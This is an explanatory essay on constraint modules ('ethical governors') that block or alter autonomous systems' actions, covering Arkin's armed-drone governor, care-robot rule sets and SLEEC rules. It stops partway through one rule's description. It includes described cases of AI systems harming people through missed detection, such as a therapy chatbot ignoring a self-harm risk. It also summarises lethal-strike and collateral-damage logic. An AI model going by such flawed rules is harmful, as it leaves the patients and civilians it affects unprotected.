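# Whether constraint modules can reliably detect ethically significant situations

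## What a constraint module is and what it has to notice

A constraint module is a component of an autonomous system that can block or change an action, or alert a person, on ethical grounds. It is separate from the component that chooses the actions. Researchers have designed such modules for armed drones, care robots, robot arms and therapy chatbots. The roboticist Ronald Arkin called his module for armed drones an "ethical governor", and some later designs have kept the name. The separation is appealing because designers can leave the component that plans and acts as it is, even if nobody can fully explain how it works, and put the ethical rules in a smaller component that people can read, test and correct.

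A constraint module can only act on what it notices. A rule against sharing medical records is useless if the module can't recognize a medical record. Noticing here means that something in the inputs sets off a check or an intervention. It need not involve awareness. The condition that sets off the check or intervention is the module's trigger. The approach depends on how reliably triggers pick out ethically important situations.

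### From proposed action to verdict

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveyed the systems that existed at the time and proposed a general architecture for them. In outline, such a system has four parts. The base controller, which may be a conventional planner, a learned policy or a language model, proposes actions to carry out the system's task. The evidence layer turns sensor readings, records and other inputs into statements such as "a hospital is nearby". The rule layer applies constraints to those statements and returns a verdict. The actuators, which are motors, speakers or network connections, carry out the actions the verdict permits.

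Let x be everything the system receives from its surroundings and a the proposed action. The evidence layer computes a set of statements s = E(x, a), and the rule layer computes a verdict v = R(s). The verdict depends on the situation only through s, so two situations that produce the same statements get the same verdict, however different they are for the people in them. No improvement to R can change that.

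An ethical feature is a property of a situation that counts for or against an action, such as harm, consent or privacy. E's task varies with the feature, so Dennis and Fisher propose a separate evidence component for each. A simulator can predict whether a robot will collide with somebody, but it is little help in working out whether a plan threatens somebody's autonomy, or whether a health worker should pass a piece of medical news to a patient's family. They also found that the published case studies either used very simple evidence reasoning or received the evidence ready-made. Those demonstrations may have shown a good deal about R, but they tested E very little.

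Later designs arrange these parts differently. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) puts the ethical reasoning before the controller proposes an action. In GRACE, a Moral Module works out from the current observations which types of action are permissible, the base controller chooses an action with those limits in mind, and a Guard checks the choice before it takes effect. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes care-robot software that runs alongside the robot's own planner and sends it tasks that override the ones already planned. Some of the statements in that system are very simple, such as "the room is too warm", which means that the temperature is 26 degrees Celsius or more. The rules operate only on the aspects of the robot and its surroundings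 that the designers selected as ethically relevant.

### The home-care robot

The roboticist Matthias Scheutz gives a higher-stakes example in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*. A robot cares for a largely immobile patient at home. It prepares food, feeds the patient and makes sure the patient takes the required medicine. Its goal is to keep the patient's pain as low as possible, but it must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication. One morning the patient is in excruciating pain. The robot detects the patient's facial expression and offers to help the patient find a more comfortable position, but the patient asks for pain medication instead. The robot repeatedly tries to reach the supervisor, but the wireless connection is down. Scheutz stipulates that the medication would be appropriate and harmless, and that the robot has this information.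 The robot must either break its duty to consult or leave the patient in needless pain.

Scheutz's robot is easy to divide into a base controller and a constraint module, though he does not do so himself. The base controller, which aims to keep pain low, proposes giving the patient one dose of painkiller. The evidence layer uses the plan, the call log and the network status to produce three statements: the action administers medication, the supervisor has not approved it, and the supervisor is unreachable. The rule layer holds a constraint that medication requires prior consultation. A dose without approval violates that constraint, so the module blocks the action and the arm does not move. The base controller then proposes something else, perhaps rearranging the pillows, which the module allows because it violates no constraint.

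The module applied its rules correctly, but the patient's pain played no part in its decision. Pain influenced the proposal, because the base controller had a goal about it, but no statement about pain reached the rule layer, and no constraint there forbids leaving a patient in agony. The module also would have done nothing if the base controller had proposed nothing. Dennis and Fisher call such designs reactive because they veto or rank the options that the base controller puts forward. A proactive design could also suggest a different course of action, but it would then have to check the situation as well as the proposals.

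### Noticing, identifying, deciding

The example of the robot's morning separates three tasks that discussions of machine ethics often treat as one: noticing that something is ethically at stake, identifying which ethical features are present, and deciding what to do about them.

For the robot, noticing means distinguishing this request from a request for tea. Identifying means recognising the pain, the patient's wish for relief, the duty to consult and the harmlessness of the drug. Deciding means choosing whether to give the dose or withhold it, and Scheutz does not say which the robot should choose. He suggests that a human carer's choice would probably depend on how severe the pain was, and possibly on the carer's empathy, willingness to ignore strict orders and ability to justify the breach to the supervisor afterwards.

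Two sources support the separation. Scheutz's list of open questions for robot builders has separate entries for detecting a morally charged context, detecting that actions are impermissible, and choosing among impermissible actions. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between recognising the morally relevant features of a situation, associating those features with reasons, and combining the reasons into a conclusion. The paper calls the ability to pick out the features moral sensitivity and treats it as the foundation of the rest, since skill in moral reasoning doesn't help an agent that has not registered the relevant facts. However, its test cases are short written scenarios designed to have moral content, so somebody has already noticed that the situation is morally significant before the model starts to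 identify anything.

A module that can manage one task may fail at another. Dennis and Fisher describe a governor for conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers, which uses raised voices as a cue. A raised voice is decent evidence of a problem between two people, but it is a poor guide to what the problem is. That may be enough if the module only has to fetch a nurse.

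Jahn and colleagues describe a case in which the module identifies only part of the ethical problem, with worse consequences. A patient writes to an imaginary therapy chatbot, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The Moral Module has two principles, one for protecting privacy-sensitive data and one for following the patient's expressed wishes. It classes the patient's location as sensitive and requires the chatbot to protect it. Privacy really is at issue, so a count of flags would record a successful detection. But nothing in the module represents a foreseeable risk of self-harm, and the chatbot does not report one. An outside adviser has to add the missing principle afterwards.

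Good outcomes are also possible with no detection at all. A locked medicine cabinet prevents unauthorised doses and notices nothing.

Noticing that something is ethically at stake may not be fully separable from identifying what it is. Whenever something is at stake, it is some particular thing, and the raised-voice cue works only because its designers judged beforehand that shouting tends to accompany distress or disrespect. Still, the separation is useful in practice, because a system that calls for help needs less information than one that has to decide what to do itself.

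### Two readings of "ethically significant"

What a constraint module has to notice depends on whether "ethically significant" is read broadly or narrowly. On the broad reading, a situation is ethically significant if the system's action affects someone for better or worse. The philosopher James Moor takes a similarly broad view in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, where he counts any robot whose actions could harm or benefit humans as a potential "ethical impact agent". Even a digital watch qualifies if it encourages its owner to be on time. On the narrow reading, the effect must also be one that should make the system act differently than it would if it pursued only its task.

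The broad reading covers almost everything the home-care robot does. Opening the curtains, the temperature of the soup, the hour at which the cleaning starts and the time the robot spends on its charger, out of reach, all affect the patient. A detector for significance in this sense would be trivial to build, since it could flag every action and rarely be wrong, but its flags would carry no information for the rule layer.

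On the narrow reading, most of these cases no longer count. Opening the curtains on an ordinary morning needs no second thought, but it does need one if the patient has a migraine, or is half dressed and facing the street. The request for painkillers still counts, because severe pain gives the patient a claim to relief that ought to affect the plan. That is an ethical judgment, and measuring the pain is not enough to make it. A camera might record the same grimace during a physiotherapy exercise that the patient has agreed to, and the robot should then generally carry on.

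Jahn and colleagues build GRACE on what philosophers call normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of particular courses of action. A sensor may be able to establish such a fact, but somebody has to supply the rule that facts of that type count in favour of a certain type of action.

A constraint module needs the narrow reading of "ethically significant" because its purpose is to affect what the system does. On that reading, a situation is ethically significant when someone's interests, rights or claims ought to change what the system does.

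Dennis and Fisher expect that most everyday situations put at most one ethical feature at stake, and many put none; their example is answering the front door. Scheutz argues that any ordinary decision can become morally charged, since robots meet things that their designers did not foresee. Both can be right. The home-care robot may answer the door five hundred times without incident before the caller is a relative whom the patient has asked not to see. This makes it hard for a designer to switch the module off during harmless chores, because ethically significant situations can be rare and still arise during any kind of chore.

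### Misses and false alarms

A detector can make two kinds of error, misses and false alarms. A miss is a failure to flag an ethically significant situation, as when the home-care robot classifies the request for painkillers as a blocked errand and starts on breakfast. A false alarm is a flag where nothing ethically significant is at stake, as when the robot stops making breakfast because the patient winced at a joke on the radio.

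*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) reports both misses and false alarms for a simulated robot-arm governor. The governor's detector is a small language model trained on descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. In testing, it classified about 73 per cent of cases correctly, but it did worse on the unacceptable ones. It missed 419 of 1,285 unacceptable cases (roughly a third) and wrongly flagged 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones (more than a fifth).

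Those test items are sentences rather than scenes a robot would face. Their labels also mark whether conduct is wrong, which is not quite the same as whether a situation is ethically significant. For example, the home-care robot's situation is significant whether or not giving the dose would be wrong.

Reducing one kind of error increases the other. The robot-arm governor converts the language model's output into a risk score and moves the arm to a safe pose when the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of the bad cases but also stop the arm unnecessarily more often. A threshold of zero would eliminate misses, but it would also prevent the arm from doing any work.

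Misses and false alarms can't be counted until someone has decided which situations are significant. Flagging the curtains is correct if any effect on the patient counts as significant, but it is a false alarm if only effects that ought to change the plan count. Two assessors who disagree about whether a patient's mild embarrassment should make the robot wait will report different miss rates for the same detector.

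Detectors also differ in how much ethical processing they do themselves, and Moor's classification of machines describes these differences. Ethical impact agents are the weakest of his four kinds. Implicit ethical agents have safeguards in their design and react automatically in fixed situations, as a cash machine does when it checks an account's funds. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may in some cases be only a matter of degree, so some constraint modules may not fit clearly into either category.

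The doubt about constraint modules is that a detector built from fixed triggers will miss ethically significant situations its designers did not list, while a detector that misses few of them must itself judge which effects on people ought to count. Designers use fixed triggers to leave that kind of judgment to humans.

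## Checking one type of action: the ethical governor for armed drones

The simplest fixed trigger is a type of action. In 2009, Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology presented an ethical governor that checks every lethal action an armed drone's controller proposes and lets all other actions through unchecked. The US Army Research Office funded the project. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) described its aim as an artificial "conscience" for robots that might act more humanely than people do under great stress.

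Unlike the home-care robot's module, the drone's governor doesn't have to detect whether a situation is ethically significant, because an attempt to kill somebody is always serious enough to check. It can also check every time, since an unnecessary check takes a little computing time and doesn't block any action.

The trigger covers only lethal actions. A drone with this governor could follow a family for hours, or pass their location to another aircraft that then bombs them, without setting off a check. Such a trigger also works best where one type of action accounts for most of the danger. In a sickroom, harmful actions look much like helpful ones, and Arkin's later governor for patients and caregivers relies on other cues.

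### From a proposed strike to a verdict

The ethical governor is named after James Watt's governor, a device that kept a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin's module sits between the drone's controller and its actuators. When the controller proposes a lethal response, the module either passes it on or replaces it with one that uses no lethal force. If it blocks the response, it also sends the reason to the operator and to the drone's planner, which can then look for an alternative.

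The governor's evidence layer computes statements from sensor data, the proposed action, mission information and any outside intelligence. One statement might be "the target is within the kill zone" (the area where the mission's orders allow attacks). The layer recomputes its statements each time the controller proposes an action.

The rule layer holds prohibitions, which forbid an attack, and obligations, which require one. Prohibitions come from the laws of war or from the rules of engagement, which are a mission's own orders about the use of force. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement. Each constraint has a description for the operator to read and a logical condition for the software to evaluate. For the prohibition on attacking cultural property, the condition is that the target is near a cultural landmark and is "discriminated", meaning that the drone has identified it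 with enough certainty as a permitted target.

Before any of this starts, the drone must have authorisation to use lethal force, military necessity must exist, and somebody must have accepted responsibility. The governor then makes four checks:

1. It checks whether the target is sufficiently discriminated. If not, the drone holds fire.
2. It evaluates every active prohibition. If the condition of even one is true, the drone holds fire.
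3. It looks for an active obligation to attack. If it finds none, the drone holds fire.
4. It searches for a proportionate way to attack. If it finds none, the drone holds fire.

Write D for the statement that the target is discriminated, F₁ to Fₘ for the conditions of the prohibitions, O₁ to Oₙ for those of the obligations, and P for the existence of a proportionate attack. The rule is then:

fire = D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ P

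It isn't enough for a strike to be lawful. Some order must also require it.

In the fourth check, the governor searches for an acceptable weapon and release position. It starts with the most effective weapon and goes through the positions from which the drone could release it. It discards any position that would violate a prohibition, estimates the deaths and damage for the rest, and keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is still too high given the target's importance, it tries a less effective weapon.

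The limit on collateral damage comes from a table that rates the military necessity of a target from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 justifies no collateral damage, 2 justifies low damage, 3 and 4 justify medium damage, and 5 justifies high damage. The designers said they made up these values for the demonstration.

People can overrule the governor whether it permits or refuses an attack. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that an operator can always stop an attack. To force an attack the governor has refused, two people must sign off, and military lawyers receive a message so they can review the decision afterwards.

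### A funeral and a convoy

The designers tested the governor in a robot simulator called MissionLab. The simulated drone follows a set flight path and may attack enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. It carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. The designers gave the targets a military necessity of 2. They made the controller propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

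In the first scenario, enemy soldiers are attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone, and the controller proposes an attack. The evidence layer's output includes the statements that the target is within the kill zone, is discriminated, is a muster (a gathering of soldiers), and is near a cultural landmark. The statements that the target is discriminated and near a cultural landmark together meet the condition of the prohibition on attacking cultural property, so the governor suppresses the attack.

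The drone holds fire because the mourners are in a cemetery. None of the four statements mentions a funeral. Even the cemetery is protected only by the designers' choice. The text of the constraint covers historic monuments and buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity, and the designers decided to count a cemetery as a cultural landmark.

Suppose the soldiers were burying their dead in an open field in the same kill zone. The designers published three prohibitions relevant to the scenarios, which forbid attacks outside the mission boundaries and protect cultural property and civilian hospitals. An attack in the field would violate none of them. The governor would then look for an obligation to attack. The designers mention one that covers enemy convoys, but none that covers musters. If there were none, the drone would hold fire, but for a reason unrelated to the funeral. If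 an obligation did cover musters, the governor would go on to choose a weapon, and it would count civilian mourners as possible collateral damage if the evidence layer had registered them.

That thought experiment is limited because the designers say they used significantly more constraints than they printed, and one of the unprinted ones might protect funerals. But such a constraint would need a statement like "the target is attending a funeral", which is much harder to produce than a position on a map.

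Arkin, Ulam and Wagner write in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that they based the funeral scenario loosely on a real event. It was probably one reported by CBS News, in which US forces in Afghanistan considered attacking a group of Taliban insurgents but held back. The military said that observers watched the group for a significant period and concluded that it was on the grounds of a cemetery, probably holding a funeral. NBC News claimed that officers had wanted to fire missiles from a Predator drone but that the rules of engagement barred attacks on cemeteries. If so, the rule that protected the real mourners was also about the place, although the people applying it had worked out what the group was doing.

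In the second scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition covers the convoy, and the obligation to engage enemy convoys applies, so the governor searches for a way to attack. It discards release positions from which a GBU-12 bomb would damage the hospital, because damaging hospitals is prohibited. It also discards those from which the bomb would damage the apartment building, because the convoy isn't important enough to justify so much harm. The position it selects spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

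No target, however valuable, can justify damage to the hospital. But the people in the taxi count only towards the damage estimate, and the convoy's necessity rating of 2 allows low collateral damage. If the designers had rated the convoy 1, the governor would have had to find a weapon that harmed no civilians or hold fire. Whether the risk to the taxi is acceptable therefore depends on the necessity rating that somebody gave the convoy in advance.

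Protecting the hospital also does not necessarily protect people near it. The designers gave the GBU-12 a radius of 500 feet for damage to structures and 2,000 feet for harm to non-combatants. A bomb could therefore land far enough away to leave the hospital standing but still within 2,000 feet of people walking towards it. The damage estimate would include those people only if the evidence layer had located them.

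Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, distinguishes two problems of proportionality in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012). The "easy" problem is choosing and aiming a weapon to limit the harm. The "hard" problem is deciding whether the military gain justifies the attack at all. If there were 200 children in a school near the target, software might find a bomb that would kill only 50 of them, but that wouldn't settle whether anyone should drop it.

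The governor's search addresses the easy problem, while humans settle the hard one before the drone takes off, when they set the table and the necessity rating. This is consistent with leaving ethical judgment to humans, but it means they must judge without seeing the street.

### How certain the drone must be

Both scenarios depend on the statement that the target is discriminated, which the rule layer treats as a single true-or-false item. In a real war, most of the difficulty of the decision would be in establishing whether that statement is true.

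The design handles this with a measure of certainty. For each candidate target, the perception system supplies a pair (p, λ), where p is a class such as "combatant" and λ is the system's certainty in that classification. Each class also has a threshold τ, set before the mission to suit its circumstances. If the threshold for combatants is 0.9 and the drone classes a man with a rifle as a combatant with certainty 0.8, it is not allowed to fire at him. It could fly closer or change its angle to get a better view.

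The governor uses λ but doesn't produce it. The designers didn't specify how the evidence layer would combine information from different sources, saying only that the method would likely involve probabilities. They assumed that accurate target discrimination is achievable "despite the fog of war", and called this "a major assumption of this research". Arkin and colleagues later conceded that such discrimination was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", though they believed that machines could eventually do better than people.

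The governor's reliability depends largely on this assumption. A certainty of 0.95 is informative only if, in the kind of place where the drone is flying, about 95 in every 100 people with that score are combatants. A perception system trained on pictures of uniformed soldiers might give high scores to farmers carrying tools, and the governor's rules couldn't correct the mistake.

The simulation did not test any of this. In both scenarios the drone identifies its target correctly, and the designers describe the taxi as "clearly identified".

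Sharkey makes a similar complaint. He calls the governor a "back-end system" that depends entirely on information from other systems that nobody has yet built, and says it has no way to tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. He is right about the governor's dependence on other systems, but he overstates his case when he adds that it has no inference engine, since the prototype's rule layer is a logic interpreter.

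### What happens when evidence is missing

An evidence layer can get a statement wrong or fail to establish it at all. The effect of a missing statement depends on which part of the rule it belongs to.

| What the evidence layer fails to establish | Effect on the strike |
| --- | --- |
| The target is a combatant | Blocked |
| An order requires the attack | Blocked |
| A hospital is nearby | Can go ahead |
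| The target has surrendered | Can go ahead |
| Civilians are in the blast area | Can go ahead, with too low a damage estimate |

For the first two, the governor lets the drone fire only if there is positive evidence that the target is a combatant and that an order requires the attack. Prohibitions, by contrast, take effect only when the evidence layer supplies the statements in their conditions, and the published algorithm has no branch for "unknown". If a hospital is missing from the map and the sensors don't identify it, no statement about it reaches the rule layer and the prohibition does not take effect.

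The two defaults interact when a target surrenders. If a target surrenders or is wounded after the drone has identified him, the algorithm has the drone hold fire and notify friendly forces to take him prisoner. But until the evidence layer detects the surrender, the rules still classify him as a combatant.

A high certainty threshold helps prevent attacks on people misidentified as combatants, but it also makes the system more likely to miss protected buildings. Suppose the evidence layer produces a statement only when its certainty reaches 0.9. A person identified as a combatant with certainty 0.6 is then safe from attack, but a building identified as a hospital with certainty 0.6 loses its protection because no statement is produced. A threshold of 0.1 would make more sense for hospitals, and the design allows this because each class can have its own threshold.

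A designer could also reverse the default by requiring a positive statement that no hospital is nearby. An outdated map would then stop the drone from firing instead of putting patients at risk. This would reduce misses but increase false alarms, and it would still protect only the kinds of places the designer had thought to list.

Arkin's laboratory later added a component that responds to such failures after the strike. This "ethical adaptor" compares the damage the governor predicted with the damage that the drone or people on the ground observe afterwards. Civilian deaths and unexpected damage raise a number that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, and as the number rises the adaptor disables the drone's weapons, starting with the most destructive. In one simulated mission, the governor predicted no civilian casualties, but ground forces found that the strike had killed two non-combatants.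 The adaptor can make later strikes less destructive, but it can detect the first error only from the deaths that the strike caused. Sharkey objects to the word "guilt" and compares the mechanism to a thermostat.

### The dispute over target discrimination

Critics of autonomous weapons focused on the statement that the governor relies on without checking. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argued that fully autonomous weapons could not meet the legal requirement of distinction, which obliges armed forces to distinguish combatants from civilians. In many recent wars, combatants have worn no uniforms and have mixed with the population. Soldiers must then judge people by their conduct, and in particular by whether they are taking a direct part in the hostilities, which has no agreed legal definition.

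Their main example is a frightened mother who runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, and hold fire. A machine might register one person running towards it and two people with weapons.

Human Rights Watch argues from such cases that identifying a combatant often requires understanding a person's intentions, and that this requires emotions, which a robot doesn't have. The first claim is convincing. The second is weaker, because a system might predict from someone's face, voice and movements that she is frightened without ever having been frightened itself. Whether it could do so reliably in a war is an empirical question.

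Sharkey argues that robots lack three things they would need to tell civilians from combatants. The first is adequate sensing. He wrote in 2012 that the sensors available then might establish that something was human but could reveal little else. The second is a definition of a civilian that a programmer could translate into code. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and Protocol I of 1977 defines a civilian only as someone who isn't a combatant. Better cameras wouldn't supply a definition, although a detector that learned from examples might not need one. The third is the common sense and awareness of the battlefield that people use when the visual evidence is ambiguous.

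His example of a weak form of discrimination is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal, then checks the signal against a database and dives at any radar that isn't friendly. It may identify the radar correctly, but it can't detect whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin agrees that the problem is unsolved. His list of "daunting problems" includes algorithms that can tell combatants from non-combatants. He replies that robots should be compared with real soldiers, who are often frightened, angry and exhausted. He doesn't expect robots to be perfect, but he is convinced that they can behave better than people.

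His evidence about soldiers comes largely from a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office on troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Seventeen per cent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels.

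These figures are disturbing, but they mostly concern misconduct, such as kicking a civilian, in which the soldier usually knows that the victim is a civilian. A governor might well prevent that sort of abuse, since it doesn't get angry and can't decide to ignore its rules. But the figures don't show how often soldiers mistake civilians for combatants, which is the rate we would need to compare with a robot's error rate.

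Some of Arkin's other reasons do concern recognition. He expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information from more sources. He also expects them to avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He thinks this contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin presents these reasons as predictions about future machines.

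His best argument is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier who waits to be sure may die, whereas a commander can accept the loss of a machine. The robot can therefore have a higher threshold for firing, which would prevent some mistaken killings even if it were no better than a soldier at recognising people.

If the perception system is unsure about the mother and her children, the governor holds fire, and the robot may do better than a nervous nineteen-year-old. But the threshold doesn't protect them if the system is confident and wrong. Caution helps only if the system is less certain in the cases where it is likely to make mistakes. Arkin hopes that engineers can achieve this, but his critics think they will fail when there are toy guns, hidden weapons or frightened people.

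Human Rights Watch and Sharkey also disagree with Arkin about what to do in the meantime. They call for a ban. Arkin (2013) says he doesn't advocate using robots as weapons but regards it as largely inevitable, and he accepts that public discussion might lead to an outright ban.

Many people might not accept a robot even if it recognised civilians as reliably as soldiers do. In an online survey that Arkin ran for the Army project, 66 per cent of participants wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. The sample wasn't representative. The typical respondent was a young American or Western European man who liked technology, though one would expect such a group to be, if anything, lenient towards robots.

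## Checking a written list of conditions: rules for care robots

Designers of care robots can write a list of conditions for the constraint module to check while the robot works. This approach suits a sickroom, where no single type of action accounts for most of the danger.

Arkin's laboratory took this approach when it adapted the ethical governor for people with Parkinson's disease. Shim and Arkin's *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* describes a robot that mediates between a patient and a caregiver. People with the disease can lose control of their facial muscles, which makes it hard for caregivers to tell what the patients are feeling. The relationship suffers, and the patient may lose dignity. The robot is supposed to step in when that happens.

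Its module has six rules, which Shim and Arkin based on clinical manuals:

| Rule | What sets it off | What the robot might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yelling | The patient's voice stays well above its usual volume for a set time | Say "Let's calm down now" |
| Foul language | The patient uses more than a set number of foul words | Say "Let's calm down now" |
| Interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver, except to say "uh-huh" or similar | Say "Let's calm down now" |
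| Silence | The patient stays quiet for longer than a set time | Ask a question or tell a joke |
| Leaving | A pressure sensor registers nobody in the patient's seat for a set time | Ask the patient to come back |
| Safety | The situation matches a risk already listed in the system | Ask everyone to stop |

The robot learns the patient's usual volume during the first few minutes of the session. When a rule fires, the robot says a line and makes a gesture, such as turning its head towards the patient. Unlike the drone's governor, this module produces its own actions.

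Shim and Arkin say they chose these six rules because they cover a broad range of cases and a robot can detect them. They left out subtler signals, such as a slight change of nuance in a sentence, as too difficult for now. The list therefore depends partly on what microphones and seat sensors can pick up. The first five rules also monitor only the patient, so a caregiver who calmly discussed the patient as if he weren't in the room would set off none of them. The fourth rule, which can prompt the robot to tell a joke, would fire if the patient then fell silent.

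Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that "the hard part is recognizing when dignity is being abridged". The published evaluation did not measure how well the robot recognizes this. An occupational therapy expert first reviewed the rules, and asked for safety to come first and for wording that didn't blame patients. According to the project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim, Arkin and Michael Pettinati then recorded simulated interventions, showed the videos to people aged 60 or older, and asked whether the robot had responded appropriately. After the study, the team planned to make the wording less accusatory and to use physiological data to detect emotions better, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Could Act as Ethical Mediators Between Patients and Caregivers*. Such interviews are a sensible way to improve how the robot responds, but because the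 researchers staged the situations, we can't tell from the videos how many slights it would miss in an ordinary conversation.

### If, then, unless

A patient who shouts because a pan is on fire also meets the condition for yelling. The safety rule might take priority, if somebody has listed kitchen fires as a risk, but the yelling rule itself has no exception for good reasons to shout. SLEEC rules make such exceptions part of the rule. The name stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, proposed them as a way to get from a principle such as dignity to an instruction that a robot can follow. One of their rules concerns curtains:

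- If the user asks the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them,
- unless the user is undressed, in which case the robot leaves them closed and explains why,
- unless the user is highly distressed, in which case the robot opens them.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) divides the statements in such a rule into two kinds. The robot establishes some by sensing, such as whether the user is undressed. The others are obligations, such as opening the curtains. In a constraint module, the evidence layer would supply the sensed statements and the rule layer would work out the obligations.

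Townsend and colleagues' method for writing the rules starts with broad principles from moral philosophy, law, professional codes and cultural sources. The designers look for places where a principle bears on something the robot can do. A principle like autonomy is too abstract for a robot to detect, so they choose a more concrete stand-in, such as whether the user has agreed to something. They then draft a rule and ask users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and others what might be wrong with it. If the answers reveal a conflict, such as one between a user's request and her privacy, the designers try to resolve it by adding an exception. A new exception can raise new concerns, so they repeat the consultation until nobody raises any more, then move on to the next rule.

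People therefore do the ethical thinking before the robot meets the patient. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that applying principles "always involves judgement", and that a set of rules about privacy may not capture everything that respect for privacy involves. They want the robot's designers to have empathy, but don't expect to build it into the robot. They call the method a proof of concept.

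The procedure ends when the people taking part run out of concerns, but they may have missed some. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a rule set is "sufficient" and call for formal criteria for when to stop.

Their own example is a home robot that finds somebody on the floor. The first version of the rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes, but forbids the call if the person doesn't assent. The exception is meant to respect people's autonomy. But an unconscious person can't assent, so the robot wouldn't call for help.

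Software can find this kind of mistake before anyone gets hurt. Calinescu and colleagues describe a checker that searches for any sequence of events in which the robot calls for help for an unresponsive person, and finds that the rules allow none. The checker can do this because people have also entered the robot's purpose and the outcomes to avoid, so it can't discover a concern that nobody has entered.

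To fix this, the exception should apply only if the person is responsive. The robot must then detect whether they are, perhaps by asking "Are you okay?" and using a learned perception system to check for a reply. The improved rule is therefore harder for the evidence layer to check. If the perception system mistakes a groan for an answer, the robot may hold back as before.

### A robot in a rehabilitation centre

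De Sanctis and colleagues applied SLEEC rules in a running system. In their scenario, a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre guides patients with diabetes through exercises, brings them meals and reminds them of their diets. A smartwatch sends the robot each patient's heart rate, activity and glucose trends. The researchers wrote nine rules for the robot, on matters such as whether to close the door during training, when to share medical data and whether to wake a patient for lunch.

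One component turns the robot's data into conditions such as "the user is not exercising". When a condition changes, a second component evaluates the rules to work out the robot's obligations, and a third translates these into tasks for the robot. Because the system checks the situation itself, it could help a patient whom the robot would otherwise ignore, as long as a rule covers the patient's problem.

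Every condition is either true or false, so a fraction of a degree can decide whether a room counts as too warm. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose applying fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to SLEEC rules. That would make the boundary less abrupt, but somebody would still have to decide how true "too warm" is at each temperature.

De Sanctis and colleagues sort the system's possible states into three regions:

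- In the **ethics-respectful** region, no rule fires.
- In the **ethics-critical** region, at least one rule fires, and the system may be behaving unacceptably, but it can return to the ethics-respectful region by carrying out its obligations.
- In the **ethics-disregarding** region, the system's behaviour is ethically unacceptable and it has no way back. A system can end up there because it has no rules, because its rules are incomplete, or because it fails to carry out an obligation.

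A "critical" situation can be routine. One rule fires whenever a patient is ready to start training, and the robot meets its obligation by greeting the patient and beginning the session.

The definition of the ethics-respectful region is more troublesome because it counts behaviour as respectful whenever no rule fires. This is safe if the rule set is complete for the people and context concerned, which De Sanctis and colleagues state as an assumption. If the rule set is incomplete, the robot might be neglecting someone in a way that no rule covers, and nothing inside the module would distinguish this from a case where all is well.

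A rule can also fire for the wrong reason. Suppose a patient's glucose drops while he is exercising and he complains of being tired, which can be a symptom of low blood sugar. One of the nine rules has the robot provide a snack and inform the nurse when a patient's glucose is low, but only if he asks for food outside mealtimes, which this patient hasn't done. Another rule has the robot encourage a patient who complains of tiredness while exercising, unless he prefers to exercise in silence. So the robot encourages him to continue. The rules wouldn't make it alert anyone to the low glucose, though its ordinary software might still notice the reading and call someone, because De Sanctis and colleagues list alerting staff to anomalies among the robot's capabilities.

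### The patient who finished the exercise

The order of the exceptions can matter as much as their content. De Sanctis and colleagues use the rule they call S2 as their main example. It applies during training:

- If the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after one minute,
- unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case the robot encourages the patient,
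- unless the robot has already encouraged the patient, in which case it asks on its screen how the patient would like to go on,
- unless the patient has physical problems resulting from the exercises, in which case the robot announces that it is suspending the session and alerts the nurse.

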